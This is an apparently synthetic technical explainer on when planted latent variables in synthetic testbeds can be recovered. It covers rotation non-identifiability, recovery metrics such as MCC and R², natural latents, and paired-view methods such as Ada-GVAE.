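# Making planted latent variables recoverable with paired views, time, labels and interventions

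## Why ordinary samples do not reveal the variables that produced them

A latent variable is a quantity that helps to produce an observation without appearing in it. For example, the position of a lamp is a latent variable of a photograph. It determines where the shadows fall, but the photograph contains only pixels. Many machine learning researchers study whether a system trained on the pixels alone learns internal variables that correspond to the lamp, the object and the camera. This is hard to check with real photographs because nobody has a list of the true latent variables.

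Researchers therefore build synthetic environments. A designer chooses some hidden variables (the planted latents), draws random values for them, and feeds the values to a program (the mixing function) that turns them into observations. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), which argues for closer ties between theory and practice in self-supervised learning, compares the mixing function to a renderer. To make a picture of a red car, a renderer needs "car" as the object class, "red" as the colour and some numbers for the position. The learner receives only the pictures, but the designer also has the inputs and the renderer's code, and can compare what the learner found with what went in. An abstraction testbed is an environment built for this comparison. It can test a trained network or a theory of which variables matter.

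One theory that needs such a test is the researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners should converge on the same variables. As quoted in the reference page *Natural Abstraction* (2022), the hypothesis is that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it is much smaller than the system, and that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts from it.

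In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) use a rotating gear to illustrate what would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. One system might track the gear's speed and its temperature, while another might track only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of summaries, whereas the hypothesis requires that learners in practice use a roughly discrete set. But when the latents are continuous and the mixing function is unrestricted, a continuous family of equally good descriptions always exists for ordinary samples, meaning observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution with no pairing, order or labels.

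### The rotation argument

Suppose each picture shows a disc, and the designer has planted two latents, z₁, which sets the disc's horizontal position, and z₂, which sets its brightness. The latents are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The mixing function f turns them into the picture x = f(z₁, z₂).

Now define two other variables:

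u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Both u₁ and u₂ are linear combinations of the independent normal variables z₁ and z₂, so they are jointly normal with mean 0. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normals, just like z₁ and z₂. Geometrically, the cloud of points (z₁, z₂) is round, and changing from z to u rotates it by 45 degrees and flips one axis, which leaves a round cloud unchanged.

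The change is also reversible, since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. That allows a second mixing function,

f′(u₁, u₂) = f((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2),

which first converts u back to z and then draws the disc as before. A disc with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0), and f′(1.41, 0) is the same picture as f(1, 1), pixel for pixel.

The data can now be fully explained either by position and brightness varying independently, with f mapping them to a picture, or by u₁ and u₂ varying independently, with f′ mapping them to a picture. Both explanations produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but in the second no single variable is the position, because raising u₁ alone moves the disc to the right and also brightens it. If a learner arrives at the second explanation, no number of further pictures will reveal an error. The same problem arises at every angle, not just 45 degrees,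 because each rotation gives another pair of independent normals and a mixing function to match.

When the mixing function is linear, the obstacle to recovering the latents is the normal distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the statistical problem of recovering independent latents from their mixtures. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) sets out the classical result that the latents of a square, invertible linear mixture without noise can be recovered, apart from their order, scale and offset, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that popular deep generative models such as variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks usually assume Gaussian latents, which brings back the rotation problem. But avoiding Gaussian latents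 does not help if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map.

### From Gaussians to any continuous latents

The proof of this is short. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, take any number of independent latents greater than one, each with a probability density, and build a map that scrambles them while leaving their joint distribution unchanged:

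1. Replace each latent by its rank in its own distribution, that is, by the probability of drawing a smaller value. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uniform value by the standard normal value of the same rank. The results are independent standard normals.
3. Rotate them, using a matrix with no zero entries, so that every new variable depends on every old one.
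4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which carries each variable back to the distribution it started with.

Suppose two latents are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values (0.9, 0.5). Step 1 changes nothing, and step 2 gives (1.28, 0). The 45-degree change used above gives (0.91, 0.91), and the way back gives (0.82, 0.82). If the second latent rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the first stays the same, the alternative latents go from (0.82, 0.82) to about (0.97, 0.50). Both alternative latents change, although only one true latent did. Yet over many draws the alternative latents are again independent and uniform. Rotating the uniform latents directly would push the corners of their square outside its original boundaries. Converting them to normal variables before the rotation and back afterward keeps all the values between 0 and 1.

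Infinitely many matrices work in step 3, so there are infinitely many alternatives. The argument holds for any mixing function, because the latents are scrambled before the function is applied. The theorem assumes independent latents, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. The proof doesn't cover discrete latents, but making latents discrete does not generally solve the problem. For example, if two latents are independent fair coin flips, then the first flip and whether the two flips match are also a pair of independent fair coin flips, and both original flips can be recovered from that pair.

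Hyvärinen and Pajunen had established the general impossibility twenty years earlier. Their conference paper, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. In his annotated list of *Publications*, Hyvärinen summarizes the 1999 journal version as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure".

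Their argument draws on a construction that Georges Darmois gave in the early 1950s. For two pixels with values x₁ and x₂, the construction takes x₁ itself as the first latent variable. The second is the fraction of pictures with the same x₁ that have a smaller x₂. This fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁, and the two variables together determine both pixels. A raw pixel can therefore pass as an independent component, and so can any smooth function of the pixels used in place of x₁. Independence among learned variables is not enough to show that a learner has found the variables that produced the pictures.

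Good prediction therefore cannot explain the convergence between learners that the natural abstraction hypothesis proposes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this problem. Two agents may make identical predictions but explain them with different latents, and the paper derives "natural latent" conditions under which one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of the other's.

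Comparing trained networks with one another does not reveal which variables produced the samples either. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the claim that networks converge on a shared representation. After they corrected for inflated similarity scores in larger networks, most of the agreement in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines the same distinction between relations and distances at local and global scales. But a rotation preserves every distance and hence every neighbour. If one network held z₁ and z₂ and another held the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, they would agree perfectly on both kinds of measure despite having different variables. One reason to use planted latents is that they let researchers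 compare networks with the true variables as well as with each other.

### Two ways out

The missing property is identifiability. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, define it relative to a chosen set of mixing functions, a set of latent distributions, and a set of harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the latents. The latents are identifiable if any two pairs of mixing function and latent distribution from these sets that produce the same distribution of observations differ only by a harmless change. Some such allowance is unavoidable. For example, Reizinger and colleagues note that a renderer could take colour as red, green and blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness, and produce identical pictures. The grades of recovery, from single variables up to whole groups, differ in how much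 the designer counts as harmless.

Buchholz and colleagues distinguish two directions of work: restrict the mixing function, or put more structure into the latents.

Restricting the mixing function helps when it rules out the alternatives. For example, if mixing must be linear, the four-step scrambling of non-Gaussian latents is ruled out because it is nonlinear and produces a nonlinear mixing function. With Gaussian latents, the scrambling is just a rotation, so the alternative mixing function is still linear and the ambiguity remains.

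Other restrictions on the mixing function vary in strength. Buchholz and colleagues proved that restricting it to conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, is enough to identify the latents in three or more dimensions if at most one latent is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably smooth. Restricting it to volume-preserving maps is not enough. If the latents are uniform, for example, any scrambling that leaves their distribution unchanged also preserves volume, so the alternative mixing function is still in the permitted class.

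Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, survey further options, including piecewise linear functions and functions in which each observed feature depends on only a few latents. They also propose their own condition, that the latents influence the features in sufficiently different ways. This requires at least twice as many features as latents, and each latent must dominate at least two features, pushing one up and the other down. Under this condition, the latents need not be independent, and every feature may depend on all of them.

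The designer of a testbed can calculate whether its images satisfy any of these conditions, because they control the mixing function and can inspect its derivatives, whereas for real images this is usually a matter of judgement. However, a renderer may satisfy one of the conditions by accident, which gives the learner a cue that the designer did not plant.

The other direction leaves the mixing function free and changes what the learner gets to see. Forré's phrase is that identifiability must be "bought back with extra structure". Four kinds of structure can do this, and each has an everyday counterpart:

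- **Pairs.** Two photographs of one room, taken from different corners, share the furniture and differ in the viewpoint.
- **Time.** In a video of a street, a car's position changes a little from frame to frame and its colour hardly at all.
- **Labels.** Holiday pictures sorted by month differ systematically in daylight, and the month is known for each picture.
- **Interventions.** Someone flips one light switch and touches nothing else in the room.

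Paired views, time, labels and interventions all add information that any alternative latents must also account for. In the disc example, suppose each picture also carries a label, "day" or "night". By day both latents have variance 1, as before. By night the variance of z₁ rises to 4, while that of z₂ stays the same. The planted latents are still independent under each label, but by night the alternatives u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A learner that requires independent latents under every label can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. The same calculation rules out every rotation except quarter turns, which only swap the latents or flip their signs.

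If night had raised both variances to 4, the cloud would have stayed round and the label would have been useless. This is why the theorems on labels require the latents to vary "sufficiently" with the label. Ruling out curved alternatives as well as rotations requires more variation than two labels of this kind provide.

### What an identifiability theorem covers

Structure in the data helps only if the learner uses it. If a video's frames are shuffled, or treated as separate photographs during training, the learner has only ordinary samples. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) expresses the general point as a "joint statement" about the world and the learner, and its theorem is an example. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls together the representations of two related views and keeps the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. If the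 latents are Gaussian and change between views in a certain simple way, the best possible solution recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. If the latents are non-Gaussian, the same learner is no longer guaranteed to recover them linearly.

The words "best possible" matter because theorems of this sort mostly assume unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the global optimum. Reizinger and colleagues stress that the theorems leave out initialisation and the course of training. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how many samples recovery takes, for latents with auxiliary labels. A network may therefore miss the planted latents even where the theory guarantees their recovery, because training stopped early or settled in a poor solution.

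A learner can still recover planted latents from ordinary samples. Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and that real data may have structure that a suitably biased learner could exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models to see how much such biases help. When a learner does recover planted latents from ordinary samples, the samples alone cannot explain it. Either the architecture or training favoured those variables, or the environment contained an unintended cue. If several learners agree on the same variables in such an environment, they may agree only because they share a bias.

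## Deciding what counts as recovery and how to score it

A learner rarely returns the planted latents exactly as the designer defined them. In the disc example, one network might measure the disc's position from the right edge instead of the left, and another might encode two mixtures of position and brightness. The designer has to choose which differences are harmless, and that choice determines whether these networks count as successes and which score is worth computing.

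### Three grades of recovery

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the planted latents, and let ẑ be the output of the learner's encoder. The mixing function turns z into a picture and the encoder turns the picture into ẑ, so together they form a map h with ẑ = h(z). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, grade an encoder by what kind of map h is.

Recovery is componentwise if every learned variable has the form ẑⱼ = hⱼ(z_π(j)), where π reorders the latents and each hⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. A stricter version requires each hⱼ to multiply its latent by a constant. Changing one latent at a time requires componentwise recovery. If the learner also has a decoder, raising the learned variable for the disc's position then moves the disc without changing its brightness. Under the looser version, we can't predict how far the disc will move, because hⱼ may stretch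 the scale unevenly.

Recovery is linear if ẑ = Az + b for an invertible matrix A. Each learned variable may then mix all the latents, so changing one learned variable can change every latent at once. Linear recovery is still enough for linear probing, in which a researcher fits a weighted sum of the learned variables to labelled examples. With enough examples, this sum gives the disc's position exactly. Without labels, the learned variables still encode the position, but the researcher doesn't know which direction corresponds to it.

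In block recovery, a set of learned variables recovers a group of latents z_S if it equals h(z_S) for some smooth invertible h. The learned variables then contain everything about the group and nothing from outside it. This lets us read off the group as a whole, for example to recognise the object in a picture whatever the camera angle.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some causal analyses don't need each latent variable to be recovered separately. To estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome, a statistician adjusts for confounders, the variables that influence both. An invertible mixture of the confounders works as well as the separate variables, because the adjustment uses only the information they carry jointly. But if the treatment or outcome is itself a latent variable, even componentwise recovery gives the wrong average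 effect when the recovered scale is stretched.

### What MCC and R² measure

The mean correlation coefficient pairs each true latent with one learned variable, choosing the pairing that makes the total correlation as large as possible:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use in this field to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. R² instead asks how well a regression function f, fitted to the learned variables, predicts a true latent:

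R² = 1 − Var(zᵢ − f(ẑ)) / Var(zᵢ),

usually averaged over the latents. Joshi and colleagues looked through 62 conference papers on recovering latents and found that 25 relied on MCC and 9 on R². The usual division of labour is the one in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), which uses MCC for componentwise recovery and R² for recovery of a subspace.

The two scores can disagree completely. Take u₁ and u₂ from the disc example, the sum and difference of z₁ and z₂ divided by √2. Each u has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each z in absolute value, so MCC is 0.71 whichever way the pairs go. Yet the change is linear and reversible, so linear R² is 1. With four independent latents of equal variance, the representation

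½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄), ½(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄), ½(z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄), ½(z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄)

has correlations of 0.5 everywhere, again ignoring signs. MCC falls to 0.5 while R² stays at 1. An MCC of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous on its own. A learner that recovers two of the four latents perfectly and fills the other two places with noise also scores about 0.5, but its R² is 0.5 as well.

The scores can also disagree in the other direction when the learned variables are nonlinear functions of the latents. Suppose a learner outputs the cube of each latent, which is a valid componentwise recovery. For a standard normal latent, the Pearson correlation between z and z³ is 3/√15, about 0.77, and linear R² is only 0.6. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, gives 1. Papers that report MCC should therefore state which correlation they use.

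MCC and R² are also on different scales. If each learned variable is a noisy copy of one latent with correlation 0.9, MCC is 0.9 and R² is 0.81. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* calls MCC the more conservative measure on the grounds that MCC ≤ R ≤ R², where R is the multiple correlation, but the second inequality is reversed for values between 0 and 1.

The choice of regression function matters just as much. A linear f tests linear recovery, while a sufficiently flexible f applied to the whole representation tests only whether the encoder has kept the information, which raw pixels would also pass. For block recovery, flexible regression becomes informative when the designer uses the learned block to predict first the latents it should hold and then the latents it should leave out. If the latents are independent, the second score should be near zero. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) report both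 R² and MCC in *CausalVerse* for methods of each kind, and a contrastive learner built for block recovery averaged 0.97 on R² but 0.43 on MCC.

### How scores come out too high

Suppose the disc's horizontal position z₁ and brightness z₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so that discs further to the right tend to be brighter. A representation that holds only z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of 0.8² = 0.64. Its average R² over both latents is 0.82, even though it has recovered only one of them and holds nothing about the part of brightness that varies separately from position.

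Yao and colleagues conclude from a simulation with three causally related latents that R² is "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability". They trained an encoder to hold only the first latent, and its R² on that latent was 0.998. But its R² was also 0.75 and 0.80 on the two latents it was supposed to exclude. When they deliberately mixed those two latents into the representation, the R² on them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, even though the representation now contained them.

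The replacement score, T-MEX, uses conditional independence. For each true latent, a statistical test checks whether the learned variable still depends on that latent once all the other latents are given. A variable that encodes only z₁ passes because it no longer varies once z₁ is fixed. The score counts the latents for which the test disagrees with the intended pattern, so lower is better. The clean encoder averaged 0.12 disagreements out of a possible three, an undertrained one 1.18 and the corrupted one 2. The score depends on the quality of the test, since a weak test on few samples would miss real dependence.

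In a testbed, the designer controls the sampler, so a simpler remedy is to train on correlated latents and score on a fresh set in which the latents are independent. The representation that holds only z₁ then gets an R² of 0 on z₂. However, the fresh set contains combinations that were rare in training, such as bright discs on the far left, and the encoder may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to which variables it holds. Reporting the scores on both sets makes this problem visible.

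Correlation between the latents also distorts MCC, raising or lowering it even when the encoder stays the same. A formula derived by Joshi and colleagues gives a learner that holds z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂ an MCC of 0.89 when the latents are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8. Yao and colleagues write that MCC reaches 1 for mixtures of this kind, but by the formula it does so only in the limit as the correlation approaches 1. For the sum and difference u₁ and u₂, a correlation of 0.8 instead lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.63.

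Three further problems have nothing to do with correlation:

- Missing latents. If the learner has fewer variables than there are latents, some implementations average only over the matched pairs. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, an encoder that kept a single latent still had an MCC of 1. Dividing by the number of true latents, with zero for each unmatched one, removes the problem.
- Angles. An encoder may represent an object's orientation by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle. MCC can match the angle with only one of them. Joshi and colleagues found scores of about 0.85 for such codes, and about 0.65 when they spread each latent over ten variables, although no information was missing.
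- Small samples. MCC picks the best match among many candidates, and with few samples some candidates match by luck. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many learned variables as samples.

They advise keeping the number of learned variables below a tenth of the number of samples. But their approximation for the chance level, √(2 ln m / n) for m learned variables and n samples, depends much more on n than on the ratio of m to n. With ten variables, it gives 0.48 for 20 samples and 0.02 for 10,000. A testbed can easily generate more samples with known latents, so there is little reason to use a small evaluation set.

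### Lower and upper references

Even a correctly computed score needs a baseline. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting every metric for a random or constant encoder of the same size. This shows how much of the score is due to chance, but not how much is due to information that is easy to read from the raw pixels. The brightness of a disc, for example, is close to a weighted sum of the pixels, and a network with random weights will often preserve it well enough for a linear probe to recover. An untrained copy of the learner's encoder, scored in the same way, is therefore a better baseline. If the trained network has an R² of 0.90 on brightness and the untrained one 0.85, training has contributed little.

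For the upper reference, the designer trains the same architecture with the true latents as labels. Chen and colleagues did this, and their supervised encoder averaged 0.99 on both MCC and R². So the other methods' low scores on those scenes cannot be due to latents invisible in the images or an encoder too small to extract them. If the supervised encoder also does badly on a latent, that latent is probably hidden in the rendered images, for example behind another object, and the designer should not penalize any learner for missing it.

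### Natural latents as a different target

All of these scores compare the learner's output with the designer's list of latents, which is itself a choice. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A learner that returns temperature and current has enough to calculate all four. Whether it has found "the" variables depends on the level of description, which neither the data nor the representation determines.

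The natural latent conditions of Wentworth and Lorell derive a target from the observations instead. The two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a latent that accounts for all the dependence between two observables, X₁ and X₂, about which their predictions agree. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

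Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

The central theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so every function of X₁ is independent of every function of X₂ given M. R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given M it is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so R is constant given M, which means M determines R.

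Natural latents can therefore be translated between agents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it as long as his is a mediator, whatever model he has. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own dependence on X₂, or he could use X₂. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers in both cases, Alice needs a latent that is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Only natural latents have this guarantee, and any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

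However, they determine each other only up to an invertible relabelling. If the natural latent is an object's colour and shape together, any invertible scrambling of the two is equally natural. The theory therefore implies block recovery. A test should use flexible regression in both directions between the learned variables and the natural latent, because a low MCC is consistent with the theory.

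Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only when some quantity can be computed without error from either observable, X₁ or X₂, and the observables are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable, and the mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ share given the latent. Given a mediator, at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty remain about a redundant variable.

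They work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, in effect which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The second batch almost always reveals the median of the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, which comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

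The example closest to a testbed is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Sometimes, over a span of time, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes nearly independent of where it started. For example, if a ball is bouncing inside one of two sealed boxes, after a while its position is unpredictable, but it is still in the same box. The box can be identified from either the early state or the late state, and given the box the two states are nearly independent, so the box is an approximate natural latent between the two times.

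A weaker, "stochastic" definition allows the latent some randomness of its own. It is easier to test in data because it requires only three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic latent always implies an approximate deterministic one. The first proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, had a faulty step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

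### Where content and natural latents come apart

For paired views, the obvious target is the content (the latents that the views share), and most theorems for this setting are about recovering it. A derivation from the definitions shows when content is also a natural latent.

Suppose two photographs of a room are X₁ = g(c, s₁) and X₂ = g(c, s₂), where c is the furniture, s₁ and s₂ are the daylight in each photograph, and g is invertible. The daylight is independent of the furniture.

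Suppose first that the photographs come from unrelated days, so their amounts of daylight, s₁ and s₂, are independent. Content is then a natural latent, because each photograph alone determines c (redundancy) and, given c, the photographs vary only with s₁ and s₂, which are independent (mediation).

Suppose the photographs are an hour apart, and s₁ and s₂ are jointly normal with a correlation ρ of 0.8. Each photograph still determines c. But given c, a bright first photograph makes a bright second one more likely, so c no longer mediates. The mediation error is the information that s₁ and s₂ share, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or 0.74 bits. Adding s₁ to the latent restores mediation but breaks redundancy, because the exact daylight in the first photograph can't be recovered from the second. Imperfectly correlated jointly normal variables have no function in common except constants, so every redundant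 variable is a function of c. No function of c mediates, so this environment has content but no exact natural latent.

| What the learner returns (ρ = 0.8) | Content recovered as a block? | Redundant? | Mediates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Yes | Yes | No |
| c and s₁ | No, it also holds style | No | Yes |
| Part of c | No | Yes | No |

A designer who picks the target after seeing the results could call either of the first two learners a success. The designer therefore has to record the target before training, along with the grade of recovery, the score and the tolerance, which is the largest error that counts as zero. At a correlation of 0.1 the mediation error is only 0.007 bits, so with a tolerance of 0.01 bits content would again pass as a natural latent. Because the designer wrote the sampler, they can calculate this error before training. If it is large, a learner that returns c has recovered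 the content, but this isn't evidence that learners converge on natural latents.

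## Using paired observations and overlapping views

Suppose two pictures show the disc at the same horizontal position but with different brightness. The planted latents (z₁, z₂) go from (1, 1) to (1, −1), so only one of them changes. The rotated alternatives (u₁, u₂) go from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41), so both change. Either picture alone fits the rotated variables, but a learner that must fit many such pairs with one variable fixed within each pair can reject them.

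A designer can add this kind of information to a testbed by changing a few latents between two pictures, making copies that always keep certain latents, or observing one scene through several sensors that each respond to only some of the latents.

| Design | What the learner gets | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a few changed latents | Which pictures form a pair, and how many latents changed | Each latent separately, if the changed sets vary enough |
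| Augmented copies | Which pictures form a pair, and how many latents never change | The content, as one block |
| Sensors with overlapping latents | Which observations belong together, and which sensor made each | Each set of shared latents as a block, and the intersections of these blocks |

### Changing a few latents at a time

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs in which the designer draws d independent latents, renders a picture, redraws k of the latents and renders again. Which latents change varies at random from pair to pair. The learner gets the two pictures and the number k, but not the identity of the changed latents. The theorem guarantees componentwise recovery if the latents are continuous, the mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse, and the data contain the right combinations of shared latents.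 The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Take all the pairs in which a certain set S of latents stayed fixed. A model that fits the data must have d − k learned variables that agree across each of these pairs.
2. If one of these variables depended on a redrawn latent, it would differ between the two pictures in some pairs. So all of them depend only on the latents in S.
3. The same holds for pairs with another shared set, S′. A learned variable that belongs to both groups depends only on the latents that S and S′ have in common.
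4. If S and S′ have only latent i in common, that variable is a function of latent i alone. Such a variable must exist, because otherwise the two groups would contain more independent variables than S and S′ have latents between them.

The learner needs k for step 1. Without it, the learner could assume that every latent had changed. No learned variable would then have to stay fixed, and the rotated variables would fit again.

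The theorem requires that, for every latent i, two randomly drawn shared sets have a nonzero probability of overlapping only in i. This holds if the latents are position, brightness and size and one changes per pair. For example, {position, brightness} and {position, size} overlap only in position. The condition fails with five latents and one change per pair, because any two shared sets then have at least three latents in common. In general, with d latents and k changes per pair, two shared sets have at least d − 2k latents in common, so the condition can hold only if k is at least (d − 1)/2.

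Pairs that differ in only one latent also give enough information, because step 3 can be repeated with more than two sets. With five latents, for example, latent 1 is the only one that stays fixed in all four kinds of pair that change another latent. The designer can therefore use a simpler check: for any two latents i and j, some pairs must change j and leave i fixed.

### The Ada-GVAE algorithm

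Locatello and colleagues' algorithm, Ada-GVAE, estimates the number of changed latents itself. It is a variational autoencoder: an encoder network turns a picture into a normal distribution for each learned variable, and a decoder network turns values drawn from these distributions back into a picture. Each training step works as follows:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives two distributions for every learned variable.
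2. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, and treat every variable below it as shared.
4. For each shared variable, replace the two distributions with a single one that has their average mean and average variance. Leave the other variables alone.
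5. Decode both pictures, then adjust the networks to improve the reconstructions while keeping the distributions close to a standard normal.

Because of step 4, each shared variable has the same distribution in both pictures, so any difference between the pictures must come from the remaining variables.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, and the algorithm correctly picks out the fourth variable. The rule can miss changes when several latents change by different amounts, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it always finds the right number of changes once the encoder has separated the latents. With divergences of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the threshold is 1.5, and the algorithm treats the third variable as shared although it changed. For normal distributions of equal variance, the divergence grows with the square of the distance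 between the means, so a latent that moves less than about 71% as far as the one that moved most will fall below the threshold.

The rule nevertheless worked well in a large study. Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five image collections, one of them photographs of a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs separated the latents better, even when the number of changed latents varied from pair to pair. Ada-GVAE did best when few latents changed. The researchers chose among trained models using only reconstruction error, not the true latents. All five collections have discrete latents, which the theorem excludes, so the results show that the method works somewhat outside the conditions the theorem covers.

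In further tests, telling the learner which latent had changed generally improved results when exactly one had changed. When several had changed and the learner was told of only one, an algorithm that treated this as the full list did worse. An incomplete list of changes in a testbed can therefore lead to worse results than no list.

Ada-GVAE does much worse on visually complex images. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, tested it on a harder set of robot-arm images and on rendered 3D objects. They measured DCI disentanglement, which scores from 0 to 1 how exclusively each learned variable predicts one latent. Ada-GVAE scored 0.11 on the robot-arm images and 0.09 on the 3D objects, while their own method scored 0.42 and 0.30. They suspect that reconstructing complex images causes the difficulty, and their method avoids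 this step because it has no decoder. Both methods have identifiability guarantees for this setting, yet neither scored close to 1.

### Telling the learner which latents a pair shares

In match pairing, the learner knows which latents the two pictures have in common. For example, every pair might show two discs of the same size, with position and brightness redrawn. In restricted labelling, the learner instead gets the true value of some latents, such as the size of each disc. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what a generative model learns if it fits such data perfectly. They distinguish two properties of the learned variable ẑ₁ that stands for size:

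- Consistency: as long as ẑ₁ stays fixed, the size of the generated disc stays fixed, whatever the other learned variables do.
- Restrictiveness: changing ẑ₁ alone changes the size and nothing else.

Match pairing and restricted labelling on size both guarantee consistency, but neither guarantees restrictiveness. For example, suppose position and brightness are independent standard normals, and the learner stores them rotated by an angle that depends on the size. The rotated variables are still independent standard normals at every size, so this model fits the pairs and the labels perfectly. It also recovers the size exactly in ẑ₁. But raising ẑ₁ alone changes the angle, so the disc moves and its brightness changes.

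Pairs in which only the size changes guarantee restrictiveness, so the designer can get both consistency and restrictiveness by including both kinds of pair. The guarantees also combine, so pairs that change only size and colour, together with pairs that change only size and position, guarantee restrictiveness for size. Either property, if it holds for every single latent, gives componentwise recovery of all of them.

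Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of simple 3D shapes, each with data that guaranteed only one of the two properties for one latent. Models that scored high on one property usually scored high on the other too. The researchers attribute this to the models' bias, since the training data did not guarantee it. So if a network separates size completely after training on pairs that share size, a designer can't conclude that the pairs were enough.

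### Shifting latents by fixed amounts

Ada-GVAE's theorem assumes independent latents. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) removes this assumption by controlling the changes more tightly. The designer adds a fixed vector δ to the latents of a scene and renders it again, using the same small set of vectors for every scene. The training data show which pictures received the same shift, but not its size or which latent it affected. The learner is trained to find an encoder and, for each shift, a constant vector δ′ by which that shift moves the learned variables.

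Let h be the map from true to learned latents. A perfect fit means that

h(z + δ) = h(z) + δ′ for every z.

Linear maps with an offset satisfy this equation, and they are the only solutions under a smoothness condition that rules out maps with a ripple repeating exactly once per shift. If the shifts cover all d directions, the learner achieves linear recovery, h(z) = Az + b, and the equation becomes Aδ = δ′. If each true shift also affects only one latent, and the learner allows only guesses δ′ with one nonzero entry, then each column of A has a single nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, every learned variable is then a rescaled copy of one latent.

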